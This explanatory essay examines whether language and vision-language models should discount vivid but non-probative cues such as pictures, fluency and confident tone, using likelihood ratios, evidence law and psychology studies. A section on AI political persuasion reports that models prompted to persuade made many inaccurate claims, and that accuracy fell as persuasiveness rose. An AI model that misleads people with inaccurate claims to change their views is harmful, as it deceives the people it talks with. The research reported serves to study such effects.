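# Should AI Systems Discount Vivid but Non-Probative Evidence?

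## What it means for evidence to be vivid but not probative

People tend to believe a claim more readily when it comes with a picture, reads smoothly, includes concrete detail, or comes from someone who sounds sure. These features often have no bearing on whether the claim is true. A *cue* is a feature of how a message is presented, rather than of its content. Evidence is *probative* if it makes a claim more or less likely to be true, given everything else known. Psychologists have long studied how cues without probative value sway people. Language models now read and answer from much of the same material that people do, and researchers have started to study whether the same cues sway them too.

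Suppose a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, rates how likely this sentence is to be true: "Macadamia nuts are in the same evolutionary family as peaches." It rates the sentence once on its own and once beside a photograph of macadamia nuts. The photograph shows what the sentence is about, but it shows nothing about botanical families. (The claim is false. Peaches belong to the rose family and macadamias to the protea family.) In 2012, the psychologist Eryn Newman and colleagues asked people about this claim and other trivia. *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* recounts that participants judged statements with such a picture true more often than statements without one. If the model's rating also rises when the photograph appears, the model seems to have made a mistake, but saying so requires a standard for how far the rating should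 have moved.

### The likelihood ratio and the weight of evidence

In probability theory, whether a new item E is evidence about a claim H depends on the *likelihood ratio*. This is the probability of encountering E if H is true, divided by the probability of encountering E if H is false. E supports H if the ratio is above 1 and counts against H if it is below 1. If the ratio is exactly 1, E is not evidence either way, however striking it is.

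The legal scholar Richard Lempert (1977), in *Modeling Relevance*, gives examples of both probative and non-probative evidence. In a criminal trial, the culprit left type A blood at the scene, and the defendant has type A blood, as does half of the suspect population. A match is certain if the defendant is guilty and has a probability of 0.5 otherwise, so the likelihood ratio is 2. Now suppose that all the suspects vote in a very conservative town, where one voter in ten backs the liberal candidate, and the jury learns that the defendant backs that candidate. Unless liberals are more likely to commit the crime, the probability of this fact is 0.1 whether the defendant is guilty or innocent, so the ratio is 1. The fact might anger a conservative jury, but it would not change an ideal juror's estimate of the probability of guilt.

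The ratio enters belief through Bayes' rule, which is simplest in terms of odds. The odds of a claim with probability p are p/(1 − p), so a probability of 0.20 means odds of 0.25, or one to four. By the multiplication rule, the probability that H is true and E turns up is P(E | H) × P(H), where the bar reads "given". The probability that H is false and E turns up is P(E | not-H) × P(not-H). Divide one by the other, and the overall probability of E drops out:

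P(H | E) / P(not-H | E) = [P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)] × [P(H) / P(not-H)]

In words, the new odds are the likelihood ratio times the old odds.

Suppose a reader gives the claim about macadamias a probability of 0.20 and then finds a short report that asserts it. The reader thinks such a report would turn up with probability 0.6 if the claim were true and 0.2 if it were false. This likelihood ratio of 3 raises the probability to about 0.43. The report also carries a stock photograph of the nuts. An editor would have picked the same photograph whether or not the claim was true, so its ratio is 1 and the probability should stay at about 0.43. A reader who treats the photograph as having a ratio of 1.5 ends up at about 0.53.

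| Stage | Likelihood ratio | Odds | Probability | Log-odds (decibans) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reading | – | 0.25 | 0.20 | −6.0 |
| After the report | 3 | 0.75 | 0.43 | −1.2 |
| Photo, correctly weighed | 1 | 0.75 | 0.43 | −1.2 |
| Photo, treated as evidence | 1.5 | 1.125 | 0.53 | +0.5 |

Even a ratio of 1.5 is enough here to move the reader's estimate past 50%, so someone who has to answer "true" or "false" now gives the wrong answer. Three cues misread this way, such as a photo, a fluent sentence and a confident tone, together multiply the odds by about 3.4, which is more than the report did.

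The last column of the table uses logarithms, which turn the multiplication into addition. In *Weight of Evidence*, the statistician I. J. Good defines the weight of evidence as the logarithm of the factor by which the evidence multiplies the odds, so "initial log-odds plus weight of evidence = final log-odds". The idea, essentially an application of Bayes' theorem, came out of wartime codebreaking. Alan Turing was using it in 1941 and named the unit a ban. A deciban is a tenth of a ban, a ratio of about 5 to 4, and Good thought it was about the smallest weight of evidence that human judgement can perceive. The report about macadamias is worth 4.8 decibans. The photograph is worth none, but the careless reader gives it 1.8.

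Log-odds also make cues easier to compare. Slides from NIST, the US standards agency, list two rival measures of probative value from the legal literature: the change in the claim's probability, and the difference between the two likelihoods. Good points out that the first measure treats a rise from 1/2 to 3/4 and a rise from 3/4 to 1 as equal, although only the second ends in certainty. It also gives different sizes to the same mistake about a cue. Misreading a photo as having a likelihood ratio of 1.5 adds ten percentage points to a probability of 0.43 but fewer than two to a probability of 0.95. The difference between likelihoods fails on another of Lempert's invented cases. If one assailant in 500 is a heroin addict, and one non-assailant in 1,000, the likelihoods differ by only 0.001, but learning that the defendant is an addict should double the odds.

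An item's likelihood ratio depends on which claims are being compared, however. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* discusses a supposed counterexample in which a witness saw a murder suspect driving into a small town before the killing. The prosecution says he came to kill, and the defence says he came to visit his mother. The sighting is equally likely on either story, so the ratio is 1, yet any court would admit it. The reply is that the sighting has a ratio far from 1 for another claim that matters, that he was in town at all. Similarly, the photograph of macadamias is decent evidence about their colour.

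The ratio also depends on background knowledge. Weights of evidence can simply be added only when the items are independent of each other both if the claim is true and if it is false, a condition Good states in *A List of Properties of Bayes-Turing Factors*. If two security cameras film the same spot from a similar angle, the second recording may add nothing once the first is known. A cue should therefore be judged by its ratio given the rest of the message, and for some cues that ratio still differs from 1.

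The same list includes a theorem of Turing's that helps explain why this matters. If a claim is true, the expected weight of evidence in its favour is positive for any relevant observation and zero for an irrelevant one. Looking at relevant evidence therefore moves a reader closer to the truth on average, while looking at a decorative photograph does not. A reader who always lets the photograph raise the odds by half will be more accurate when the claim happens to be true and less accurate when it happens to be false.

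### Probative value and unfair prejudice in law

Courts faced a version of this problem long before AI researchers did. Rule 401 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, published by the U.S. Courts, counts evidence as relevant if it has "any tendency to make a fact more or less probable" and the fact matters to the case. Lempert translates this as a likelihood ratio other than 1. Irrelevant evidence is inadmissible. Rule 403 also lets a judge exclude *relevant* evidence if certain dangers, such as unfair prejudice, substantially outweigh its probative value. The drafting committee's note, reproduced in Justia's *Rule 403* (2013), defines unfair prejudice as "an undue tendency to suggest decision on an improper basis", commonly an emotional one.

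The U.S. Supreme Court applied the distinction in *Old Chief v. United States* (1997), in which a man was tried for having a gun after a felony conviction. The name of the earlier offence was relevant because it helped to prove the conviction, but it could also lead jurors to find him guilty on an improper basis. Since he had offered to admit the conviction, the Court held that the trial judge should have kept the name of the offence from the jury.

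Lempert separates two failings that lawyers often call "prejudice." In the first, which he calls an estimation problem, jurors misjudge the likelihood ratio. If they suppose that one non-assailant in 10,000 is a heroin addict, when the true figure is one in 1,000, they will multiply the odds of guilt by twenty instead of two. The second, prejudice proper, changes how probable guilt must be for a juror to convict, but not how probable the juror thinks it is. A juror who would regret convicting an innocent person ten times as much as acquitting a guilty one should convict only above a probability of about 0.91. If the juror learns something that makes the defendant seem evil, and the regret is then only five times as great, the threshold falls to about 0.83. A juror who puts the probability of guilt at 0.87 would therefore acquit a likeable defendant and convict one who seems evil.

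Treating the photograph of macadamias as evidence with a ratio of 1.5 is an estimation problem in this sense. A photograph could also change what a reader is willing to do without changing what the reader believes. Nobody can distinguish these two effects using only the final decision, which is all that many experiments on models record.

The courtroom analogy is imperfect because a judge can keep evidence from the jury, while a language model usually gets all the text at once. The model has to do its own *discounting*, which means giving a cue less influence on a belief than it would otherwise have, or none at all.

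### Attention, memory and belief

"Vivid" can mean that something holds attention, stays in memory, or is convincing, and it is easy to confuse these meanings.

Pictures are often meant to hold attention. Since December 2024, the federal rules of evidence have had a separate Rule 107 for illustrative aids, which a party may show to help a jury understand the evidence. Under the rule, an illustrative aid "is not evidence" and normally stays out of the jury room during deliberations. Similarly, a photograph of macadamias can legitimately help a reader who has never seen one understand what is being described.

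Remembering something well is not itself an error, but it can lead to one. In the work that introduced the term "availability heuristic," the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had people listen to lists of names. Some lists contained 19 famous women and 20 less famous men, and others contained 19 famous men and 20 less famous women. Afterwards, most listeners judged that the sex with the famous names was more numerous. The famous names did come to mind more easily, but the listeners mistakenly relied on that ease to judge how many there were.

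The likelihood ratio determines only how much a piece of evidence should change a model's belief. A model can spend a paragraph describing the photograph, or mention it again much later in the conversation, without making an error about peaches. The error occurs if the photograph changes the probability the model assigns to the claim.

### What "belief" means for a language model

All this assumes that a model has something worth calling a probability for the claim. In *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021) defend attributing beliefs to models with an argument the philosopher Daniel Dennett made about raccoons, that treating the animal's internal states as beliefs lets an observer predict what it will do. They define a belief as an informational state, separate from any motive, that responds to new information and shows some logical consistency. This definition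 does not require consciousness, or a view on whether models have it. The properties it does require come in degrees. The models they tested, which were tiny by present standards at about 100 million parameters, stayed consistent across paraphrases of the same question less than 70% of the time.

Researchers measure a model's belief in a few ways. They can ask the model to state its confidence as a number. They can also use token probabilities. At each step, a model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next, so the probability of "true" relative to "false" can stand in for a degree of belief. Or they can make the model choose an answer, perhaps repeating the question to see how often it gives each one. With any of these methods, they compare the answer before the new text or image with the answer after it. If a model goes from 0.43 to 0.53 after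 seeing the photo, dividing the new odds by the old gives 1.5, which is the likelihood ratio the model has in effect assigned to the photo. The measures can disagree, and it is hard to elicit a probability that means anything.

Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) ran this kind of before-and-after test in *From Evidence to Belief*. They define evidence as irrelevant to a claim when the claim is equally probable with or without it, which is again a ratio of 1. To create irrelevant evidence, they paired each question with a passage belonging to a different question. On a set of trivia questions, average stated confidence fell from 0.827 to 0.690 for GPT-3.5-turbo and from 0.915 to 0.878 for GPT-4o, both now old models. So irrelevant material can lower confidence as well as raise it. These models may not have been misjudging a fixed claim, though, because the test measured confidence in whatever answer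 the model gave. GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy also fell, from 0.846 to 0.698, so part of its drop in confidence may have been justified by its worse answers.

Studying a model's choices raises the same problem that Lempert found in juries. In *Images Amplify Misinformation Sharing in Vision-Language Models*, Plebe, Douglas and colleagues (2025) asked four older models to predict whether a fictional user would reshare news items, shown with and without their pictures. The picture raised resharing by 14.5% for false news and by 5.3% for true news. This is a concern for anyone who lets a model run a news feed. But willingness to share can change without a change in belief, and the models were predicting someone else's behavior, so the result is at best indirect evidence about what they took to be true.

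Even in a well-designed test, the total score can hide an image's effect on individual answers. *It's Not What the Image Shows* (2026) reports on 13 models that had to label sentences as figurative or literal. Attaching an image that fitted the sentence changed 15.9% of the labels, and attaching a misleading one changed 14.7%. Agreement with the human majority barely changed, from 54.4% without an image to 53.7% with a fitting one and 54.7% with a misleading one, because the new errors and new successes cancelled out. The models were not judging truth, but the same cancelling could hide a photograph's effect on judgements of true and false claims, and researchers would have to compare answers item by item to see it.

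### The stages of training

A model's answers, including its answers to claims with photographs attached, result from its training, which for most current models has four stages. In *pretraining*, developers train a network to predict the next token in a very large body of text, adjusting it to give the actual next token a higher probability. Vision-language models also learn from images that come with text. *Instruction tuning* continues the training on requests paired with good replies, so that the model answers a question it might previously have just continued with more text.

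In *preference training*, people or other models compare replies, and the developers make the preferred sort of reply more likely. In *reinforcement learning on checkable answers*, the model attempts problems, typically in mathematics or programming, whose solutions a program can verify, and training strengthens whatever led to a correct result. The score in this last stage depends on whether the answer is right, rather than on what people happened to write, as in pretraining, or what a judge happened to like, as in preference training.

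## When a persuasive cue carries information about truth

The photograph of macadamia nuts would be evidence for the claim beside it if the editor attached photographs only to claims that a botanist had approved. Whether a photograph, smooth wording or a confident tone is probative therefore depends on the claim and on what the person judging it already knows.

*The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth* (Reber and Unkelbach, 2010) discusses a finding that German students were better than American students at judging whether San Diego or San Antonio has more people. The Americans knew both cities, while many of the Germans had heard only of San Diego and so could choose the one they recognized. Foreign newspapers write more about large cities, so someone abroad who has heard of a city has some evidence that it is large. Chernobyl is an exception because it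 is famous for a nuclear accident, and people give recognition less weight when they know they recognize a city for a reason unrelated to its size. A cue's *ecological validity* is how well it tracks the truth in the environment where people use it.

### Confidence before and after a check

Suppose speakers state 80% of true claims confidently, but only 50% of false ones. Confidence then has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. A listener who knows nothing else about a claim and gives it a 50% chance of being true should raise that to about 62% after hearing it stated confidently.

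These figures could arise if there is a good argument behind 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones, and if speakers sound confident 90% of the time when their argument is good and 40% of the time when it is bad, whether or not the claim is true. The share of true claims stated confidently is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80, and the share of false ones is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.50.

Now the listener examines the argument and finds it good. A good argument has a ratio of 0.8/0.2 = 4, which raises the probability from 50% to 80%. Among claims with good arguments, speakers sound confident 90% of the time whether the claim is true or false, so the ratio for confidence falls to 1. The tone was informative only because it suggested a good argument, and the listener has already counted the argument. Counting the tone as well would multiply the odds by 6.4 and give a probability of 86%, which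 is too high.

Finally, suppose that all false claims come from liars, who have learned to always sound confident, while honest speakers behave as before. The ratio is now 0.8/1 = 0.8, so a confident tone counts slightly against the claim.

| What the listener knows | Confident if true | Confident if false | Likelihood ratio | Probability before and after hearing the tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else about the claim | 80% | 50% | 1.6 | 50% → 62% |
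| The argument is good | 90% | 90% | 1 | 80% → 80% |
| Liars always sound confident | 80% | 100% | 0.8 | 50% → 44% |

In most real settings, some false claims are lies and others are honest mistakes. Suppose 60% of false claims come from liars, who always sound confident, and the rest come from honest speakers, who state them confidently half the time. Speakers then state 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 80% of false claims confidently, the same share as for true claims, so confidence doesn't help a listener tell true claims from false ones. A listener needs some idea of who is speaking and why to judge how much evidence a confident tone provides.

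### How an argument screens off authority

One fact *screens off* another if, once the first is known, learning the second doesn't change the probability of the claim in question. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and AI researcher, illustrates this in *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007) with a sprinkler that runs for 10% of the night. When it is on, the pavement has a 90% chance of being slippery. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance at 9%. Someone who also knows that the sprinkler is on should put it at 90%, the same as if they knew only about the sprinkler, because night matters only by making the sprinkler more likely to be on.

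Yudkowsky applies the idea to a famous geologist and a teenage delinquent who each assert something surprising about rocks. A listener with no other information gives the geologist's statement a probability of 90% and the teenager's 10%. But if both then present equally good technical arguments, with references that check out, the geologist has at best a minor advantage. If instead one speaker gives a detailed explanation and the other relies on leaps of faith, learning that they have the same credentials does little to reduce the difference in their credibility.

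The reason for the asymmetry is that truth affects expert opinion by way of the arguments. True claims tend to have good arguments in their favour, and experts form their opinions by looking at those arguments. If that is the only connection, then

P(truth | argument, expert) = P(truth | argument)

In the earlier example, the speaker's tone corresponds to the expert's opinion. The liars add a second connection, because their tone depends on their lying as well as on their arguments. Checking the argument therefore does not bring the ratio for confidence back to 1. Among claims with bad arguments, honest speakers sound confident 40% of the time and liars 100%, so the ratio is 0.4.

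Even when nobody is lying, the equation holds only if the listener knows and understands the whole argument. Yudkowsky concedes that "in practice you can never completely eliminate reliance on authority." An expert is more likely to know of counterevidence that the argument leaves out, and may judge a difficult step using intuitions that took thirty years to acquire. Yudkowsky would therefore believe a statement about Bayesian probability slightly more if it came from the physicist E. T. Jaynes than if it came from himself. But a strong argument can override this small advantage, and Yudkowsky has found a minor error in one of Jaynes's books.

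How much value a cue retains depends on how accurate the check is. Suppose the listener in the confidence example judges the quality of an argument correctly only 80% of the time. An argument that looks good to this listener is in fact good in 94% of cases if the claim is true, but in only 50% if it is false. Among arguments that look good, the speaker will have sounded confident in 87% of cases if the claim is true and 65% if it is false. Confidence therefore still has a ratio of about 1.34, which is lower than the original 1.6 but above 1.

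The economist Robin Hanson, commenting on the essay, objected that full technical cases are rare and that the arguments people present are often only a small part of what convinced them. Yudkowsky agreed, but replied that people usually give authority too much credence when they can partly evaluate the arguments. A commenter in 2024 thought the opposite error had become common, because popular cranks are practised debaters and their audiences overestimate their own ability to follow the technical details. An audience that checks most of an argument may still miss the one flaw that ruins it. These disagreements are about how well people check arguments, not about the probability theory. A language model that can verify a calculation gains little from considering the author's tone, but it may need such cues when it reads a report of an experiment it cannot repeat.

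### The defence of fluency as a sign of truth

Fluency is how easily someone processes a message. People tend to judge statements true more often when they are fluent, and repeating a statement makes it more fluent. Reber and Unkelbach argue that this tendency, which psychologists have often treated as a bias, is usually reasonable. They adopt the philosopher Alvin Goldman's view that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, and they count a process as reliable if it is right more often than chance.

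Their calculation covers only statements that a person has met before. By Bayes' rule,

P(true | fluent) = P(fluent | true) × P(true) / [P(fluent | true) × P(true) + P(fluent | false) × P(false)]

If repetition makes true and false statements equally fluent, then P(fluent | true) = P(fluent | false), and so P(true | fluent) = P(true). In that case, if most of the statements a person meets are true, most of the fluent ones are too.

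The assumption gives fluency a likelihood ratio of exactly 1. The probability that a statement is true then depends only on the share of statements that are true, and a reader who ignored fluency would arrive at the same figure. Reber and Unkelbach suppose that people call fluent statements true 60% of the time, a figure they take from an earlier experiment. If 90% of the statements are true, these people are right in 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 58% of cases, which is better than tossing a coin. But someone who called every statement true would be right in 90% of cases. The argument supports trusting what people say in a mostly truthful environment, but it does not show that fluency helps separate true statements from false ones.

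A footnote in the paper gives a reviewer's alternative calculation, which includes statements that nobody has ever made. If one possible statement in 1,000 is true, and a third of the true statements but only one in 1,000 of the false ones become fluent, then fluency has a likelihood ratio of about 333. A fluent statement still has only a 25% chance of being true, because so few possible statements are true. Fluency is strong evidence here, presumably because it suggests that somebody has asserted the statement before. But a reader with the statement on the page already knows that somebody has asserted it, so its fluency adds much less evidence.

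There are also reasons to think fluency has a ratio above 1 among statements people actually encounter. Reber and Unkelbach point out that the pyramid of Cheops has only one true height and many possible false ones, so the true figure should turn up more often than any particular false one. True statements must also be consistent with each other, and other experiments have found that people process coherent groups of words more easily.

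The evidence for a direct link between truth and ease helps their case less. *Truth feels easy* reports five experiments with 712 participants, who found statements easier to read when they knew them to be true. There was no such advantage for statements whose truth they did not know, which are the ones for which a reader would most need a cue.

Where someone first encountered a statement also matters. Mikell and Powell (2025) point out in *Illusory implications* that having heard something before is a reasonable sign of truth if it means that someone asserted it. Having read it in a true/false quiz is no reason to believe it, since quizzes include false statements on purpose. Many experiments on repetition present statements in similar settings, so they show that people apply a habit where its usual justification is missing.

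### Learning to read fluency the other way

If people trust fluency because it has accompanied truth in their experience, different experience should change how they interpret it. *Reversing the Truth Effect* (Unkelbach, 2007) tested this in three experiments. The first confirmed that people judged fluent statements true more often. The second began by training participants on easy statements, such as "A day has 24 hours" and "Aluminum is heavier than gold", with feedback on their answers. Some participants saw the true statements in easy-to-read, high-contrast colours and the false ones in low contrast, while others saw the reverse.

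The participants then judged obscure statements, such as one about how cactuses reproduce, without feedback. Those who had seen fluent statements turn out true judged high-contrast statements true more often, while those who had seen fluent statements turn out false did the opposite. In the third experiment, people trained on colour contrast also became less inclined to believe statements they had seen before, although their training had not involved repetition. They seemed to have learned something about ease of processing in general, not just about colours.

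This transfer has limits. In later experiments that varied colour and repetition at the same time, people reversed their interpretation of colour but still took repetition as a sign of truth. A short training session may not outweigh a lifetime of hearing true statements repeated.

Telling people where statements came from can have an even larger effect. In *Fluency and positivity as possible causes of the truth effect* (2011), Unkelbach, Bayer and colleagues showed students 60 statements and, after a break, asked them to judge 120, half of them old and half new. Students who had no information about the first set judged between 69% and 75% of the old statements true, depending on the type of statement. The figure was about 80% for students told that the whole first set was true, and between 14% and 19% for those told that it was all false. These students may have relied on remembering the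 statements rather than on how easy the statements felt. Either way, they treated the same cue as evidence for or against a claim depending on what they knew.

### Text written to persuade

Reber and Unkelbach name product marketing and political campaigns as exceptions to their defence, because marketers and campaigners may repeat false claims on purpose. Readers sometimes take this into account. *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* (Hassan and Barber, 2021) describes a study in which a newspaper interview repeated one claim several times. Readers who saw the repetition as an attempt to persuade them believed the claim less, which worked against the usual increase in belief from repetition.

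Language models can now produce persuasive text in large amounts. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, December 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. The researchers instructed 19 models, since surpassed by newer ones, to argue for assigned stances on 707 political issues. Participants talked with a model for two to ten turns and rated their agreement with the stance from 0 to 100. The researchers measured persuasion by comparing these ratings with those of a control group. Another model, using web search, scored the accuracy of 466,769 factual claims from the conversations. On a sample, its scores correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

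The most persuasive of eight prompting strategies told the model to focus on facts and evidence. It moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a prompt that only told the model to be as persuasive as it could. With the facts prompt, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, but only 62% were accurate. With other prompts, it made fewer than 10, and 78% were accurate.

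The researchers also tried two ways of adapting open models for persuasion. In one, a second model predicted which of at least 12 possible replies would be most persuasive, and the system sent that reply. In the other, they trained the models on successful conversations. They also compared two versions of GPT-4o, and explicitly told one model to make things up.

| Change to the model | Persuasion (points) | Share of claims that were accurate (percentage points) |
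|---|---|---|
| Choosing the reply predicted to persuade most | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of the older one | +3.50 | −12.53 |
| Training on persuasive conversations | +0.26 (not significant) | +4.89 |
| Telling the model to use made-up information | −0.73 (not significant) | −2.51 |

In the first two rows, persuasion rose and accuracy fell. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that combining the most persuasive options moved opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average condition. With that combination, 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

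These results show that a feature people find convincing can be a sign that a claim is less likely to be accurate. The odds that a claim from GPT-4o was accurate were about 1.6 to 1 under the facts prompt, compared with about 3.5 to 1 under other prompts. Learning that a claim came from a fact-packed conversation should therefore cut the odds of its being accurate by more than half. The results do not overturn the assumption that people mostly meet true statements, since about 70% of the claims were accurate even at maximum persuasion. They also apply only to the individual claims, not to the political stances, many of which are not simply true or false. Because the researchers chose the stance each model argued for, the model's support was no evidence that the stance was right.

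The inaccuracy seems to have been a by-product of persuasion rather than its cause. Telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive, and Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that inaccurate claims helped once they controlled for the total number of claims. In *Language models are persuasive* (2025), Tom Stafford considers the study good news for human rationality because the models succeeded by offering evidence and argument instead of psychological tricks. Stafford also expects people to stop trusting models that often mislead them.

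Later work makes the first point less reassuring. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that the number of checkable claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasion between conditions, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. If listeners had been filtering out false claims, the number of accurate claims should have been the better predictor. Listeners seem to have responded partly to the number of claims, whether or not they were accurate. People may also struggle to learn to distrust misleading models. Unkelbach's participants learned from feedback on statements whose truth was obvious, but someone discussing immigration policy with a chatbot is seldom told afterwards which of its claims were false.

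Other features of persuasive text may still distinguish truth from falsehood. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), human and AI persuaders tried to lead people to a right or a wrong answer. Those arguing for the right answer used more mathematics and more appeals to general principles, while those arguing for the wrong one more often acknowledged the other person's position. In that setting, acknowledging the other side was weak evidence that the speaker was arguing for the wrong answer, though many listeners might take it as a sign of fairness. These patterns may not last, since a dishonest persuader who knows about them can add mathematics to a false argument.

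Listeners can also benefit from knowing what a speaker is trying to do. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent made it less persuasive. The warnings tested in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) told people that models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, and one version also named the side the model was instructed to argue for. Such knowledge changes how much a confident tone should count as evidence. But these warnings don't identify which claims are false, so they may also lead people to doubt accurate ones.

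## Images and vivid description

Psychologists call the effect of the macadamia photograph *truthiness*. A picture on the same subject as a claim makes people more likely to judge the claim true, even if the picture contains no evidence either way. Several experiments have reproduced the effect, but it is small, and vivid material in general persuades people less than is commonly believed. Pictures also change language models' answers, but often not in the same way as people's.

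### Pictures and judgements of truth in people

Newman and colleagues pooled several experiments and found an average truthiness effect of d = 0.23, meaning that a picture raised truth judgements by a little under a quarter of a standard deviation. *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* reports that, for the effect to occur, the picture has to relate to the claim and the same person has to see some claims with pictures and others without. It also notes that in one study, pictures raised truth judgements for positive claims but not negative ones.

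That last condition fits the usual explanation, which is fluency, or how easily a claim is processed. A photograph of macadamias brings macadamias to mind, so a sentence about them is easier to process than a preceding one without a picture. If every claim has a picture, none feels easier than the rest.

The same paper describes three attempts to find the effect in conditions closer to social media, where a post usually has a source as well as a picture. In the first, 87 students at the University of Oslo rated 60 statements from 1 ("definitely false") to 6 ("definitely true"). Each statement appeared with an expert source, a layperson unconnected to the subject, or no source, and half had a picture. For example, some students saw a figure for the university's student numbers attributed to the university, and others saw it attributed to a restorer called Ingvild Fosse. The second experiment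 added repetition, and the third used German headlines laid out like Facebook posts.

| Experiment | Participants | Average rating with a picture | Average rating without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements and sources (Norway) | 87 | 4.06 | 4.04 |
| The same, with some statements repeated (Norway) | 91 | 4.21 | 4.18 |
| Facebook-style headlines (Germany) | 64 | 3.63 | 3.58 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Pictures had no detectable effect even on the third of the statements that had no source, so the results don't show that people ignore a picture once they have a source to go on. The researchers speculated that the sources on the other statements may have drawn the students' attention away from pictures altogether. They could also have missed a small truthiness effect, since all three differences were in the expected direction and they had chosen their sample sizes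 to detect medium-sized effects.

In the first experiment, statements from experts averaged 4.36 and statements from laypeople 3.73, a gap about thirty times as large as the one between statements with and without pictures. People were right to give the source the most weight, because a university is in a better position than a restorer to know how many students it has.

An early study found that people thought the reasoning in neuroscience articles was better when the articles included a brain image, but a large replication found little or no effect.

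### Vivid prose

In 1982 the psychologists Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed experiments testing the common assumption that concrete, colourful language persuades better than plain language, and found little support for it. The main exception was that a single case history often influenced people more than statistics did. But case histories and statistics also give the reader different information, so vividness may not be the reason.

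A later meta-analysis by Blondé and Girandola (2016) found that vivid messages were somewhat more persuasive on average. This is compatible with the earlier result if the effect is real but so small that it may not show up in individual experiments. Vivid messages hold attention and stay in memory, which may be why people overestimate how persuasive such messages are.

### Pictures that push a model's answers in one direction

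If a vision-language model had the human tendency, it would judge a larger share of claims true when they came with pictures. Plebe and colleagues came close to testing this when they gave models 500 news items from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, half true and half false, with and without their pictures. The models were GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku, LLaVA-1.6 and Qwen2-VL, all now old. The models often refused to play an unpleasant character reading controversial news, so the researchers asked them to predict what a user with a given personality or background would do.

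Pictures increased resharing by 14.5% for false news and 5.3% for true news, relative to the rates without pictures. These percentages differ partly because the models shared less false news to begin with, so the same absolute increase would be a larger percentage for false items. But the absolute increase was also larger for false news, by about 2.5 percentage points. Claude 3 Haiku was the only model that did not show this larger increase for false news. Blank images did not significantly change resharing compared with text alone, so the increase depended on what the pictures contained.

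This resembles truthiness, but the experiment measured sharing rather than belief, and its pictures came from the original posts, so some may have looked like evidence. *Multilingual MultiModal Misinformation* (Borenstein, Warren et al., 2026) examined misleading posts on X in seven languages and found that images giving a slanted view of the truth were among the most common kinds. A model that believes a post because of such an image has misjudged bad evidence. The resharing experiment could not separate that mistake from being swayed by a picture that is not evidence at all, such as a photograph of some nuts beside a claim about botany.

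In *Real Images, Worse Judgments*, Jiang, Ning and colleagues (2026) used a task in which there is less reason to treat the picture as evidence. They asked five older open models to rate about 2,100 English words for concreteness, from 1 to 5, and for how easily the word brings an image to mind, from 1 to 7, then compared the ratings with existing human ones. The ratings are supposed to describe each word in general, so a photograph of one landscape does not make "nature" a more concrete word. People rate its concreteness at 2.92. Qwen2.5-VL rated it 3 when the word came with a white square or random noise, and 5 with either of two photographs.

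Photographs that matched the word tended to raise ratings, but when the researchers shuffled the photographs so that each word had the wrong one, ratings moved in no consistent direction. The increase from matching photographs made ratings of abstract words less accurate and often made ratings of concrete words more accurate. For Qwen2.5-VL, the typical error on abstract words rose from 0.77 without a picture to 1.07 with one, while the error on concrete words fell from 1.14 to 0.82. The improvement on concrete words doesn't necessarily mean that the model was using the photographs well, because anything that raised every rating would help with words it had been rating too low.

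Fifty people rated 500 of the words for imagery, and their ratings also rose when a photograph replaced a white square. But many of the models' shifts were significantly larger, and the models' ratings lost accuracy more broadly.

The researchers also told Qwen2.5-VL that the image might be irrelevant and that it should rate the word alone. This reduced errors mainly on words that are hard to picture, and the original prompt still did better on concrete words. The instruction seems to have weakened the upward push on ratings in general, including where that push had happened to correct a mistake.

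### Pictures that make answers unstable

An image can also change a model's answers without shifting them in a consistent direction. The clearest evidence comes from *It's Not What the Image Shows*, which introduced the Misleading-Image Stress Test (MIST). Each of the test's 200 sentences contains a phrase such as "kick the bucket", which can mean dying or literally kicking a bucket. A model gives each sentence one of four labels, from fully figurative to fully literal. It does so with no image, with an image of the meaning the sentence uses, and with an image of the other meaning. The instructions are to judge the sentence and ignore any image.

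The researchers expected each image to pull labels towards the meaning it depicted. Across all thirteen models, attaching a matching image changed 20.5% of the labels and attaching a misleading one changed 19.4%. For the seven models that agreed most with human annotators, the figures were 15.9% and 14.7%. GPT-5.2 changed about 10% of its labels, and the much smaller Qwen2-VL-7B changed about 40%. The models always gave their most probable answer, so random sampling does not explain the changes.

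Some of this could be ordinary sensitivity to any change in the prompt. To check, the researchers kept the image but deleted the paragraph telling the model to ignore it. That changed 11.6% of labels, fewer than adding the image did.

This result differs from truthiness in the direction of the changes. A model gave different labels under the two images in 17.1% of cases. Only 37% of those differences followed the picture, whereas about half would have if the differences were random, and most would have if the images had been persuading the model. Among the seven steadier models, 71% of the changes did not cross the line between figurative and literal. A model might switch between "fully figurative" and "weakly figurative", for example. The models' overall accuracy barely changed, so it did not reveal these shifts.

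The macadamia claim, which had a probability of 43% after the short report, illustrates the difference between bias and instability. A model with the human bias multiplies the odds by 1.5 whenever a photograph appears, and ends at 53%. An unstable model might multiply the odds by 1.5 for one photograph and divide them by 1.5 for another, ending at 53% or 33%. Both models will sometimes switch from "false" to "true" because of a picture that should not matter, but over many claims, only the biased model judges more of them true. Averaging a model's answers over several different pictures could reduce the instability but would not remove the bias.

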